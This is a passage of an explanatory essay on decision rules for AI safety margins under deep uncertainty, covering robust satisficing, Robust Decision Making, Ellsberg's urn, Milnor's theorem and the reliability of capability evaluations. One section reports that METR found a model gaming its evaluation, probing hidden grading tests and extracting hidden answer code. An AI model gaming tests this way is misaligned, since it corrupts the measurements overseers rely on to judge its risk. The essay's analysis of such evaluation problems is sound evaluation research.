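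Suppose a developer whose best guess of the gap is 5 points is choosing between two monitoring systems. The first fails if the gap is between 12 and 13 points but works for every other gap up to 60. The second works up to 14 points and fails for every larger gap. The first has a robustness of 7 points and the second has 9, so the developer would install the second, although the first works for a much wider range of gaps.

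Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't local, because the sets usually grow without limit and nobody has to assume that the guess is correct. This reply doesn't help with the monitoring systems, where the first failure determines the ranking however far the sets grow. He also says that a different best guess will usually change the decision, which is awkward if the guess is nearly worthless.

The objection is much weaker for a margin on a single scale, though. A margin that is too narrow for one gap is too narrow for every larger gap, so the margin that withstands the largest error also covers the widest range of gaps. The objection applies more strongly to the version with ε, because the developer has to start from its estimated probabilities. If the developer's estimated probability of the 30-point gap were 6 per cent instead of 2, with the 5-point gap correspondingly less likely, the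 20-point margin would have an expected loss of 9 units and no margin would meet a limit of 6.

Ben-Haim also cites theorems showing that, under particular conditions, any change that increases an option's robustness increases its probability of success. A developer could then maximise that probability without knowing what it is. The developer would first have to show that the conditions held, and the probability could still be very small.

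### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making, which doesn't start from a single guess. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The work usually goes through five steps:

1. The analysts and the people affected agree on the options, the uncertainties, the measures of success and a model that connects them.
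2. The analysts run the model on a computer for each option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which an option fails.
4. They compare what each option gives up in order to avoid failure.
5. They revise the options, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and an action to take if it appears, and then run the model again.

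The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used this method in a study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people with water. The study, published in 2012, combined different assumptions about river flow, demand for water and the running of the reservoirs into 23,508 futures, and simulated each one month by month to 2060. One measure of success was whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet. Another was whether an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year flowed from the upper basin to the lower one. (An acre-foot would cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot.)

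The analysts found that the lower basin was vulnerable under existing management when the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought in which flow averaged less than 13 million. They didn't have to say how likely this was. They then tested four packages of measures, including water conservation, reuse and desalination. In the simulations, managers introduced the measures one at a time whenever lake levels or recent flows dropped below a set trigger. In the futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A third cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion a year but gave less protection, and none of the four was enough in every future.

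This study shows that the method can turn a vague worry about drought into a specific condition managers can watch for, but not that the resulting plan is better than one based on expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the method's developers want to test whether it improves decisions, but that long-term policies take decades to play out. An AI developer would learn sooner about common errors in its tests, though not about rare catastrophes.

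Mengesha's proposal to use Robust Decision Making for AI risks would give a developer a reason to revise its options as well as compare them. Suppose the developer in the example adds a new option. Under this option, it plans to keep a 20-point margin, runs the extra round of elicitation described earlier, which catches 80 per cent of 30-point gaps, and widens the margin to 40 points if there is an alarm. Ignoring any loss from the test itself, the expected loss is about 4 units under the best guess and 27 units if the gap is 30 points, so the worst expected loss is about 4 + 23ε. This stays within the 6-unit limit for ε up to nearly 9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a fixed 20-point margin.

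Adding a test and a planned response helped the developer more than any change of decision rule could with the original three margins. But the gain depends on how good the test is. If it caught only 20 per cent of the 30-point gaps, the new option would tolerate an ε of about 1.1 per cent, hardly more than the fixed margin does.

### Whether robust satisficing relies on hidden probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad trace the appeal of robustness to the worry that the policy with the highest expected value on our best estimates could be catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. It seems unwise to ignore those probabilities, as people would if they followed the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate change, which is to make the best estimates they can and then maximise expected value.

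They think the same worry counts against worst-case expected value, since that rule gives the most pessimistic distribution more weight than all the others. They imagine two tax policies that do about equally well at both extremes, while one does much better in moderate conditions. Worst-case expected value might lead a planner to choose the other policy because it does slightly better at the pessimistic extreme. A robust satisficer would look at how each policy performs across the whole range.

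But to say that a policy is acceptable under more of the plausible distributions, we need a way to measure "more", and Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this measure is implicitly a probability. In 1972 the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed measuring robustness by counting acceptable outcomes. They acknowledged that this was equivalent to treating every outcome as equally likely and giving acceptable outcomes a value of 1 and the rest 0.

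The same problem arises in the example if the developer counts the gaps for which each margin keeps the loss to 10 units or less. The 20-point margin succeeds for two of the three gaps, but this count treats the gaps as equally likely. If the developer replaced the 30-point gap with ten gaps from 26 to 35 points, the same margin would succeed for only two of twelve, even though the model and the evidence were unchanged. Analysts who simulate thousands of futures face the same difficulty, because the share in which an option succeeds depends on how they chose the sample.

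Counting distributions instead of states may not help. If the developer assigns a probability to each distribution, it can average them to get a single probability for every state, which returns it to the ordinary expected-value rule. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that probabilities apply to a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the evidence is too weak for any single distribution to be the correct one, a measure of how many distributions support an option isn't a probability. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct set exists. The reply also fails when the developer counts states, because exactly one capability gap is the true one.

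Ben-Haim denies that his theory assumes equal likelihood, since an info-gap set carries no information about how likely its members are. This is fair, because an info-gap analyst compares the sizes of errors and doesn't need to count anything. But when several quantities are uncertain, someone still has to decide what makes one error larger than another, and that decision can affect which option ranks first. For example, they would have to decide how many points of error in a capability score are equivalent to a 10 per cent error in the reliability of a safeguard.

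### Why good enough and not best

A developer that wants robustness could still aim for more than good enough. In the 1960s Martin Starr proposed the domain criterion, under which a decision maker chooses the option that is best under the largest share of probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the distributions to voters to explain why anyone would instead count those under which an option is acceptable. Starr's criterion works like an ordinary election, in which each voter backs one candidate, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

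Ordinary elections suffer from vote-splitting. In one example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone. If someone adds a second combined policy with a slightly larger subsidy, the majority may split into two groups of 30 per cent, and the tax-only policy wins. Under approval voting, most of the majority would approve both combined policies, and one of them would win. Votes on safety margins are especially prone to splitting, because a developer can always add another option a point or two away from an existing one.

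Approval voting avoids vote-splitting only if the standard for approval doesn't change with the list of options. People who use Robust Decision Making often judge options by regret, which depends on that list. In a 2000 study, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two in 1,611 futures, looking for the policy with low regret across them. Adding a fourth policy that outperformed the other three in some futures would have raised their regret there without changing their results. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard. They also argue that regret is the wrong measure for catastrophes, because runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

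A fixed standard can leave a developer without an answer, as in the top row of the table, where no margin is good enough even if the best guess is right. It can also produce ties. A 45-point margin that always lost 9 units would meet a limit of 10 as securely as the 40-point margin, even though it does worse in every listed state. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using robust satisficing as a first test, then applying other criteria, such as ruling out options that are never better, to choose among those that pass.

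The analogy with voting gives only limited support to satisficing, because it favours approval voting over just one rival. Many other voting methods exist, and some need no standard of acceptability. Mogensen and Thorstad call this the strongest obstacle to justifying the norm.

### Who sets the good-enough level

In the example, the developer keeps 40 points if it accepts an expected loss of 8 units or more, and 20 points if its limit is between 5 and 8. Whoever sets the limit therefore largely decides the margin. Ben-Haim treats how much robustness is enough as a value judgement, and says the required outcome might come from a statute, stakeholders or a company's need to break even. Mogensen and Thorstad could find no rule in the main texts on Robust Decision Making for what counts as a small regret, and presume that decision makers choose their own standard. Letting a company choose its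 own standard is reasonable when it is risking its own money, but less so when the public bears the risk.

Other fields often decide in public what level is good enough. The Colorado study's requirement of 7.5 million acre-feet a year reflects a 1922 agreement that divided the river's water between the upper and lower basins. Dutch flood engineers work to a legal standard for the risk of death, and aircraft designers must meet a safety factor set by regulators. AI developers that sign the EU code, however, define their own risk tiers and judge for themselves which margin is appropriate.

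A developer could abuse this. If it wanted the 20-point margin, it could announce that it would not accept an expected loss of more than 7 units. That limit would sound stricter than a rival's limit of 10, but it would rule out the wider margin because of the delay. Fixing the limit before testing the model would make this harder, although a developer might still guess which limit would suit it.

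A government has a better claim than a developer to decide how much risk the public should bear, because voters can remove it and it can compare the danger with others it already regulates. But it may know far less about the tests, and a limit written into law could soon be out of date. The two could divide the work, with officials setting the largest acceptable probability of severe harm and the developer showing which margins meet that limit and how wrong its estimates could be before those margins failed to meet it. Officials would still have to consider the benefits of earlier release, because a limit on harm alone always favours the widest margin, and some members of the public lose from delay.

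They would also have to decide how much error in the probabilities a margin should withstand. A developer could truthfully report that its 20-point margin kept the expected loss below 6 units without mentioning that this held only for an ε of up to 1 per cent. If it had to publish the whole table, officials could see how small an error would make that claim false. They could then ask for evidence that the probabilities were that reliable, or require a 40-point margin.

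## What the theorems about rational choice prove

A developer could find all the practical arguments so far reasonable and still not know which rule to use. Some theorists try to settle the question by listing conditions that any rational person's choices should meet, then proving which decision rules meet them. How strongly such a proof supports a rule depends on whether the conditions are as reasonable as they look.

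### Savage's theorem and the sure-thing principle

Leonard Savage, who had proposed minimax regret in 1951, published the best-known argument for expected value three years later. He started from a person's choices instead of their probabilities. An option, in his framework, is a list of outcomes, one for each state. His main conditions are roughly these:

- The person can compare any two options, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
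- If two options have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which option the person prefers. This is the sure-thing principle.
- The person's ranking of outcomes does not depend on which state is the true one.
- Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.

Savage proved that, under a few further technical conditions, such a person chooses as if they assigned one probability to each state and one value to each outcome, and always took the option with the highest expected value. He put almost no limit on what the probabilities can be. A developer facing deep uncertainty may have no basis for comparing some options, and so might also reject the first condition.

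The sure-thing principle has attracted the most argument. Suppose a developer is choosing between two monitoring systems and would lose 50 units with either one if the capability gap is 30 points. With the first system, it would lose 1 unit if the gap is 5 points and 20 if the gap is 15. With the second, it would lose 6 in both cases. The 50-unit loss is the same with either system, so under the sure-thing principle, changing it to zero for both should not affect the developer's choice. Under maximin, the change does affect the choice. When the loss is 50, the systems tie because their worst outcomes are the same. When it is zero, the second system is better because its worst loss is 6 and the first system's is 20.

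The sure-thing principle also affects how people respond to new information. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, explains that it allows a person to compare two options given some news by looking only at the states the news leaves open. For someone who assigns probabilities to the states, this means updating those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Such a person decides by what can still happen and also carries out the plan that looked best at the start. Anyone who gives up the principle must sometimes either take into account states that the news has ruled out or abandon the original plan.

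### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that violate the principle but that many people find sensible. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a version in which an urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays 10 units.

| Bet | Payment if black | Payment if red | Payment if yellow | Lowest expected payment |
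|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |

Many people prefer "black" to "red", and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Both times they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, one third and then two thirds. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the opposite. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same amount on yellow, and the pairs differ only in whether that amount is 0 or 10.

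Worst-case expected value leads to these choices, as the last column shows. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule by weakening the conditions for expected value. They assumed that people can mix options by lottery, and that mixing each of two options with the same certain outcome doesn't change which one they prefer. They also assumed that someone who is indifferent between two options will find a mixture of them at least as good as either. In the urn, a bet on red and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 in the worst case, but tossing a coin to decide which to hold gives a one-third chance of winning whatever the proportions are.

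Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person who meets these conditions and some standard ones acts as if they had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected value across the set. Their theorem does not determine how large the set should be, so a developer cannot use it to choose between 1 and 5 per cent of doubt about its estimates.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that the choices people typically make in Ellsberg's urn experiment are a mistake. In everyday life, a person who offers you an odd bet may have rigged it, so avoiding unknown odds is a good habit, but people also apply it to an urn that nobody can tamper with. If this is right, the habit may still suit some AI dangers, because an attacker will look for the requests on which a model's safeguards are weakest, but it is less suited to measurement errors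 that nobody caused on purpose.

### Reversed plans and unwanted tests

The main argument against Ellsberg's choices is that new information can lead people who make them to pay for a bet they could have had for free. Suppose such a person can bet on "black or yellow" for free. For a small fee, they can instead wait to hear whether the ball is yellow, collect 10 units if it is, and otherwise choose between black and red. They pay the fee and plan to choose red, because "red or yellow" is worth at least 6.7. Then they learn that the ball isn't yellow. The chance of black could now be anything from one third to certainty, so black is worth at least 3.3, while red might be worth nothing. They switch to black and end up with "black or yellow" minus the fee.

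A person who foresees the switch can avoid it by refusing to learn whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this no better than switching, and say a statistician who chose not to examine all the available data should be embarrassed.

A developer could be in the same position. Suppose it knows from long experience that the probability of a 30-point gap is 2 per cent, and it can run a free test for such a gap. The test's error rate is somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent, but nobody knows where. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.) If the error rate is 25 per cent, an alarm raises the probability of a 30-point gap to 0.015 ÷ 0.26, or about 5.8 per cent. If the error rate is 75 per cent, the absence of an alarm raises it to the same figure.

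Whatever the test shows, then, the highest plausible probability rises from 2 per cent to 5.8, past the 5 per cent switching point. Under worst-case expected value, the developer will widen its margin to 40 points and lose 8 units. If it never looks at the result, it will keep its margin at 20 points and expect to lose 5 units. It would therefore give up almost 3 units to avoid seeing the result of a free test. A developer using the expected-value rule would settle on a single error rate. If that rate were 50 per cent, the test would be uninformative and the developer would keep its margin at 20 points.

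Siniscalchi replies that people who refuse information in such cases do so to control their own later choice, not because they object to information itself. In his example, a person must bet that a ball is "black or yellow" or that it is "red". If they could first learn whether the ball is yellow, and could commit in advance to a bet for each answer, they would choose "black or yellow" if it is and "red" if it isn't. They would then win on either red or yellow, which raises their lowest expected payment from 3.3 to 6.7. Without being able to commit, they would choose "black or yellow" either way and gain nothing from the information.

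This is a fair account of the urn, but it is awkward for the developer, whose best commitment would be to keep 20 points whatever the test showed. A company that committed in advance to ignoring a safety test might not reassure outsiders.

People can also keep to their plans by changing how they update. Hanany and Klibanoff proposed discarding any probability distribution that would upset the original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this lets money already spent affect decisions. Suppose that, before learning whether the ball is yellow, someone can pay to receive 10 units if it is. If the price is 3 units, they pay it and plan to bet on red, but if it is above 3.3, they don't pay and plan to bet on black. Once they hear that the ball isn't yellow, the two situations differ only in the money already spent, but they bet on different colours. Siniscalchi shares some of these misgivings,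 but he regards the objection as a matter of taste and sees no logical fault in the method. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* argues that Al-Najjar and Weinstein rely too heavily on Ellsberg's examples and that many of their points do not apply to more recent theories.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) try to cover future theories too. A person who dislikes unknown odds would rather bet that a fair coin lands heads than bet on a claim with unclear evidence, such as that a model has some hidden skill. They would also rather bet on tails than bet that the model lacks the skill. Suppose they are about to learn whether the coin and the claim match, meaning either heads and the model has the skill, or tails and it doesn't.

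If the coin and the skill match, a bet on heads wins whenever a bet on the skill does, and a bet on tails wins whenever a bet against the skill does. The person then has no reason to prefer one bet in either pair. If they don't match, a bet on the skill wins exactly when the coin lands tails, and a bet against it wins exactly when the coin lands heads. The person must like tails at least as much as heads, or heads at least as much as tails. In the first case, a bet on the skill is at least as good as a bet on heads. In the second, a bet against the skill is at least as good as a bet on tails. So at least one of their two original preferences is certain to disappear, whatever they learn. Elga and Gustafsson show that someone who foresees this will accept a small penalty to avoid learning whether the two match, although they could have kept what they had without one.

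The proof assumes that the person has complete and consistent preferences, ignores states they have ruled out, and takes their own later choices into account. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that philosophers have raised many objections to inferring that an exploitable person is irrational. A person who sticks to their original plan also avoids being exploited. The proof does not cover minimax regret, under which a person has no fixed ranking of options.

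### Elga's case for exact probabilities

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, had already argued against using a range of probabilities, even in cases that seem to call for one. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems silly to give an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and more honest to give a range such as 10 to 80 per cent.

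But suppose someone with that range is offered two bets in quick succession. With the first, they lose $10 if the next object is toothpaste and win $15 if it isn't. With the second, they win $15 if it is toothpaste and lose $10 if it isn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. A person with an exact probability for toothpaste will take the first bet if that probability is below 60 per cent and the second if it is above 40, so they always take at least one. But a person with the range who judges each bet by itself, on its worst-case expected value, rejects both, because the expected loss is $5 on the first at 80 per cent and $7.50 on the second at 10 per cent. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would turn down both bets.

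A developer could make the same mistake by deciding related questions in separate meetings. Suppose it puts the probability of a 30-point gap between 1 and 10 per cent. The team that sets the margin calculates that the expected loss from a 20-point margin could be as high as 3 + 0.10 × 100 = 13 units, so it chooses a 40-point margin, which loses 8. Another team considers an insurance policy that costs 3 units and pays 100 if the gap is 30 points. At a probability of 1 per cent, the expected payment is 1 unit, less than the policy costs, so this team declines. The developer loses 8 units whatever the gap is. With the 20-point margin and the policy, it would have lost 6 in every case, assuming that money could make up for the harm.

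In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler answers that the person in Elga's story knows both bets are coming and should consider this when deciding on the first. After accepting the first bet, they would take the second even under worst-case expected value, because it turns a gamble into a certain $5. Knowing this, they should accept the first. The developer's two teams would likewise find the better combination if they considered the margin and the insurance together.

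Chandler also notes that Elga offers no further argument for his main premise. Chandler proves that at least one decision rule for ranges of probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker version of that premise, though the most permissive rules fail even the weaker version. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise consider Elga's assumptions too strong. Elga's argument is therefore a good reason to judge related decisions as a package, but a weaker reason to insist on exact probabilities.

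### How an extra option can change a choice

Minimax regret has its own problem, which arises without new information about the world. Suppose a developer faces two possible states and can choose A or B.

| Option | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Largest regret with A and B available | Largest regret with C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 11 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 20 | not available | 20 |

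The developer chooses B. Then someone proposes C, which would lose nothing in state 1 and 20 units in state 2. The developer doesn't want C, but now switches from B to A because the lowest possible loss in state 1 has fallen from 4 to 0, which raises B's regret there from 7 to 11. Theorists call this menu dependence. The developer would choose B over either A or C alone, but chooses A when all three are available.

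Adding C doesn't change the losses from A and B, but under minimax regret, a manager who wanted A could get it by adding C to the agenda. A supporter of the rule can say that C matters because it shows how much the developer could have saved in state 1, but a developer that uses the rule should still settle its list of realistic margins before anyone calculates the regrets, to prevent this kind of manipulation. Under expected value or maximin, a new option may win, but it never changes which of the old ones is better.

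### Milnor's conditions for complete ignorance

Maximin and giving every state equal probability have comparable flaws. In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor listed conditions that we might expect a decision rule under complete ignorance to meet, and proved that no rule meets them all. Each of the rules below violates a condition that seems harmless.

| Rule | Condition that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
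| Equal probabilities | Listing a state more than once should change nothing | The developer keeps 40 points with three gaps listed, but 20 points if it splits the smallest gap into 19 states with the same losses |
| Maximin | Adding the same loss to every option in one state should change nothing | The developer prefers A to B, but prefers B if both lose 20 units more in state 2 |
| Minimax regret | A new option should not change the ranking of the old ones | The developer prefers B to A until someone proposes C |

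The conflict appears even with two options and two states. Suppose one option loses 4 units in state 1 and 10 in state 2, and another loses 10 and 4. Someone who knows nothing about the states should be indifferent, because swapping the names of the states turns each option into the other. Now add 5 units to both options in state 2. If this changes nothing, the person must also be indifferent between losses of 4 and 15 and losses of 10 and 9. Both add up to 19, and the same steps work for any two options with equal totals, so the person has to go by totals, which means treating the states as equally likely. But if they list state 2 twice, the totals become 34 and 28 and the tie disappears. (With three or more states, Milnor also needs the condition about new options to show that the person must go by totals.)

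Chandler describes a related problem with assigning equal probabilities. If you know nothing about a quantity, you presumably know nothing about its reciprocal either, but you can't spread probability evenly over both. Suppose a model's capability grows by between 1 and 4 points a month, so that it takes between 5 and 20 months to gain 20 points. There is an even chance that it will take more than 8 months if all rates are equally likely, but more than 12.5 months if all times are equally likely.

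Milnor's theorem applies to people who have no evidence about which states are more likely. A developer that has tested several models usually has some evidence, so it can reject the condition that swapping the states makes no difference. If it thinks a 5-point gap is far more likely than a 30-point gap, it can use unequal probabilities and divide a state's probability when it splits that state. It would then meet all three conditions in the table. But Milnor's result doesn't show that the developer's probabilities are good. A developer with no relevant evidence must still decide which condition to give up.

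### When a robust choice matches a pessimistic probability

Abraham Wald, who developed maximin, also proved a theorem that shows how robust and expected-value rules can agree. The simplest version of this complete class theorem assumes finitely many options and states, and a developer who can choose between options by lottery and judges each lottery by its expected loss in each state. A choice is undominated if no alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under these assumptions, every undominated choice has the lowest expected loss under at least one probability distribution over the states.

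With two states, each option is a point on a graph, with its loss in each state on a separate axis. Lotteries fill in the space between the points, and the undominated choices lie along the edge nearest to zero. A straight line can touch that edge at any of these choices without cutting through the shape, and its slope gives the probabilities under which that choice minimizes expected loss.

The lotteries are essential. Suppose one option loses 0 units in state 1 and 10 in state 2, a second loses 10 and 0, and a third loses 6 in both. None of the three dominates another, but the third never has the lowest expected loss. It beats the first only if the probability of state 1 is below 40 per cent, and beats the second only if that probability is above 60 per cent. If the developer can toss a coin to choose between the first two, the coin toss has an expected loss of 5 in both states and so dominates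 the third option.

As an earlier section showed with an invented example, a developer that uses worst-case expected value with just over 3.1 per cent of doubt keeps the same 40-point margin as an expected-value developer that puts the probability of a 30-point gap at just over 5 per cent. An observer who saw only the margin could describe either developer as cautious about its estimates or as pessimistic about the gap. A critic who wanted a narrower margin would need to persuade the first developer with evidence that its estimates were more reliable than it feared, and the second with evidence that its estimate of the gap was too high.

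A series of choices can distinguish the two developers even when a single choice can't. In Ellsberg's urn, choosing "black" over "red" fits a probability of less than one third for red, while choosing "red or yellow" over "black or yellow" fits a probability of more than one third. No single probability supports both choices. The minimax-regret developer's switch from B to A is similar. An expected-value developer would choose B over A if it put the probability of state 1 below 59 per cent, but would choose A from all three options only if it put that probability between 59 and 71 per cent. To make the same choices as the minimax-regret developer, it would have to change its beliefs about the world because someone had proposed C.

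The rules can therefore recommend the same decision about a single release for different reasons, and still recommend different decisions over time. For one decision about a margin, the choice of rule may matter less than the probabilities and losses used in it. The choice of rule matters more when a developer must decide which tests to run, respond to their results, or set a policy for many models.

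### Coherence and accuracy

A developer's choices can be consistent and still rest on false beliefs. If it put the probability of a 30-point gap at one in a billion and consistently acted on that figure, it could meet all of Savage's conditions. Elga, who argues that rational people have exact probabilities, allows that the same evidence might permit more than one exact probability. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that the Bayesian method does not tell people what makes a belief reasonable or how to form one.

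None of these theorems supplies the probabilities, the losses or the size of a margin. One developer could put the probability of a 30-point gap at 1 per cent and keep a 20-point margin, while another with the same test results could put it at 10 per cent and keep a 40-point margin, and both would be coherent. To find out whose probability was more accurate, they would need evidence of how often tests like theirs miss a gap that large.

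## How reliable AI risk estimates are

There is only a short record of how accurate earlier tests and forecasts were, and it includes large errors in both directions. Most of it concerns what models can do, with very little on the harm people could do with them.

### What two test results measure

METR expresses many of its results as time horizons. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got three answers. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it used its submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would mark them, and in another it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

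| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR trusts |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the time horizon of leading models doubling every four months. The treatment of cheating changes the estimate from 11.3 hours to 270, or about four and a half doublings, which at that rate equals about a year and a half of progress.

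How a developer should score a model's cheating on a test depends on the risk being tested. If the developer wants to know whether the model can complete a long research project, it should count a stolen answer as a failure. If the concern is cyberattacks, a model that finds and exploits a flaw in the test has shown some of the ability the developer is worried about.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A poor measurement doesn't have to prevent a decision if other evidence puts the model well below the threshold.

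In the second case, which involves no cheating, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave one model scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the same day in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. It measures whether the player finishes and how few actions the player needs.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other harness uses OpenAI features designed for the model, which preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and was at least 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's features.

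OpenAI had already found in July that two such settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Even so, many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with a 7.8 per cent score from GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard harness, as The Next Web notes in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the other harness to see what a model can do with its maker's own features. A developer setting a safety margin needs the higher result, because an attacker will use whatever works best. A tester who used only the standard harness would have underestimated the model's performance by 37 points, even with no scoring errors.

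The time horizon and the ARC score measure capability, but risk also depends on attackers, safeguards and damage, so neither one estimates risk. ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and don't represent the real world's complexity.

### Levels, trends and real work

The rate of progress seems easier to measure than the level a model has reached. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, that is nearly five months of progress. ErnestScribbler also says that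 METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time, but he could not test this.

A developer could therefore have a fair estimate of how much capability its model will gain before the next test but a much poorer estimate of the model's capability today. The part of its safety margin that allows for growth would then rest on better evidence than the part that allows for testing error.

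Uneven capability scales can also make risk estimates less reliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, 20 points just below the danger threshold may cover far more ability, or far less, than 20 points lower down.

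Benchmarks can also overstate what models do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents were completing 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those taking four to eight. Even METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, from four months earlier, would have suggested more than half. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* nevertheless uses such data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam attributes this to test designers favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.

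METR has started adding tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful.

An average success rate can also understate the risk when the concern is misuse. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts at a task with a 25 per cent success rate has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A model too unreliable for a company's routine work could therefore still be useful to an attacker who needs only one success and can recognise it.

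### How forecasts compare with outcomes

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subject and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 of the 172 questions to be settled. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

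| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |

The superforecasters' 2.3 per cent estimate for the Olympiad is close to the 2 per cent that the developer in the invented example gives to a 30-point gap. Still, four questions are weak evidence of a general bias. All four depend on how fast language models improved in the same few years, so a single surprise could explain all the errors. The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts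 expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. A developer can easily compare its forecast with a simple trend and ask more than one person for a forecast.

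Short-run accuracy is not a reliable guide to whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

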